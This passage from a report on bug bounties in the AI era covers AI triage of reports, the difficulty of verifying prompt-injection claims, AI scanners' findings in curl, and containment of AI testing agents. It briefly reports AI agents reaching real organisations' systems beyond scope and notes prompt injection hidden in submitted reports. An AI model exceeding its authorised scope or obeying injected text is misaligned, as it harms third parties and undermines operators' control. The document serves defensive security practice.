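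HackenProof says AI handles 70% of its reports without human help. Kakavas reports in *Agents vs. agents* that an AI agent at the software company Elastic triages reports for $2 each and matches human decisions 85% of the time. A tool can have a high match rate and still reject many valid reports. If only 5% of reports were valid, a tool that rejected everything would be right 95% of the time. A company should ask what share of valid reports its tool rejects, and have people recheck a sample of the rejections. Nitu argues in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage* that a general-purpose model can't triage reliably until it has information about the product, and that people should keep the final decision. A triage agent also reads text from strangers, so a report could contain a prompt injection.

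Some companies now pay less for flaws that machines find easily. GitHub rewards low-risk findings with merchandise instead of money, and Google has shifted its Android and Chrome bounties towards flaws that are harder for AI tools to find. Paying less makes sense if the company runs those tools itself. Otherwise it discourages outsiders from reporting flaws that criminals can find just as easily. Such flaws can be severe. CodeWall, for example, says an automated agent found the way into McKinsey's Lilli database. OpenAI, by contrast, has raised its security rewards.

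### Why AI behaviour is harder to verify

To check a crash report, a triager can run its reproducer in an isolated copy of the program and use software to detect whether the program crashes. If it doesn't, the triager can usually reject the report after one try or ask for more details. A report about a model's behaviour takes more work to check, especially if it is false.

Suppose each try takes five minutes. Rejecting 100 false crash reports, at one try each, would take about 8 hours. If 100 false reports each claimed a prompt injection that works one time in ten, the triager would need 29 failed tries to reject each claim with 95% confidence, or about 240 hours in total. A real attack with that success rate would usually work sooner, after ten tries on average.

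The evidence is also easier to fake, because anyone can type a conversation that never took place. Even a genuine conversation can mislead. A model asked for another customer's address may make one up, in which case the researcher has found a hallucination, not a data leak. To tell the difference, the company has to check whether the address is in its records.

AI companies can therefore ask for a different kind of reproducer: the exact text of the attack, the model version, the account settings, and how many runs succeeded and failed. A unique identifier for each exchange, as NCSC and UK AISI recommend, lets the triager find it in the company's own log instead of trusting the researcher's copy. Marked data in a test account can show that private information leaked. These requirements would still exclude some real findings, such as harm that develops over weeks of conversation or a failure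 seen only once.

### AI agents as testers

Companies now run AI tools against curl too, with varied results. In June 2026 a Trail of Bits engineer spent a week on the code, apparently with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. The curl team had confirmed one as a vulnerability by the time Stenberg (2026) wrote *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*.

In November Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that examines open-source software, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three more weren't bugs, and the fix proposed in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. The scanner found many real bugs but often misjudged which ones mattered. The 11% confirmation rate was below average for the year, but the maintainers had recently become stricter about what they count as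 a vulnerability.

Although most of its findings are minor, the same tool had already helped find curl's first high-severity flaw in three years. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported in September that a malicious server might be able to run code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg thought a successful attack unlikely but praised the report and its reproducer. His team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*).

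Agents that test live systems need stricter limits than tools that read source code. In several evaluations in 2026, AI agents reached the systems of real organisations, so companies should enforce scope technically as well as in writing. The operator should run the agent on a network that can reach only the systems in scope, give it passwords only for test accounts, and cap the number of requests. These controls must be outside the agent so that it can't change them. The operator should also check the list of permitted addresses for services that fetch other addresses on request, the weakness that attackers could exploit in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

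A company with a public bounty can't control the computers on which outsiders run their agents, but it can offer those outsiders a separate copy of the product that contains only invented data and has no connection to other companies' systems. It can also automatically suspend test accounts that exceed the request limit.
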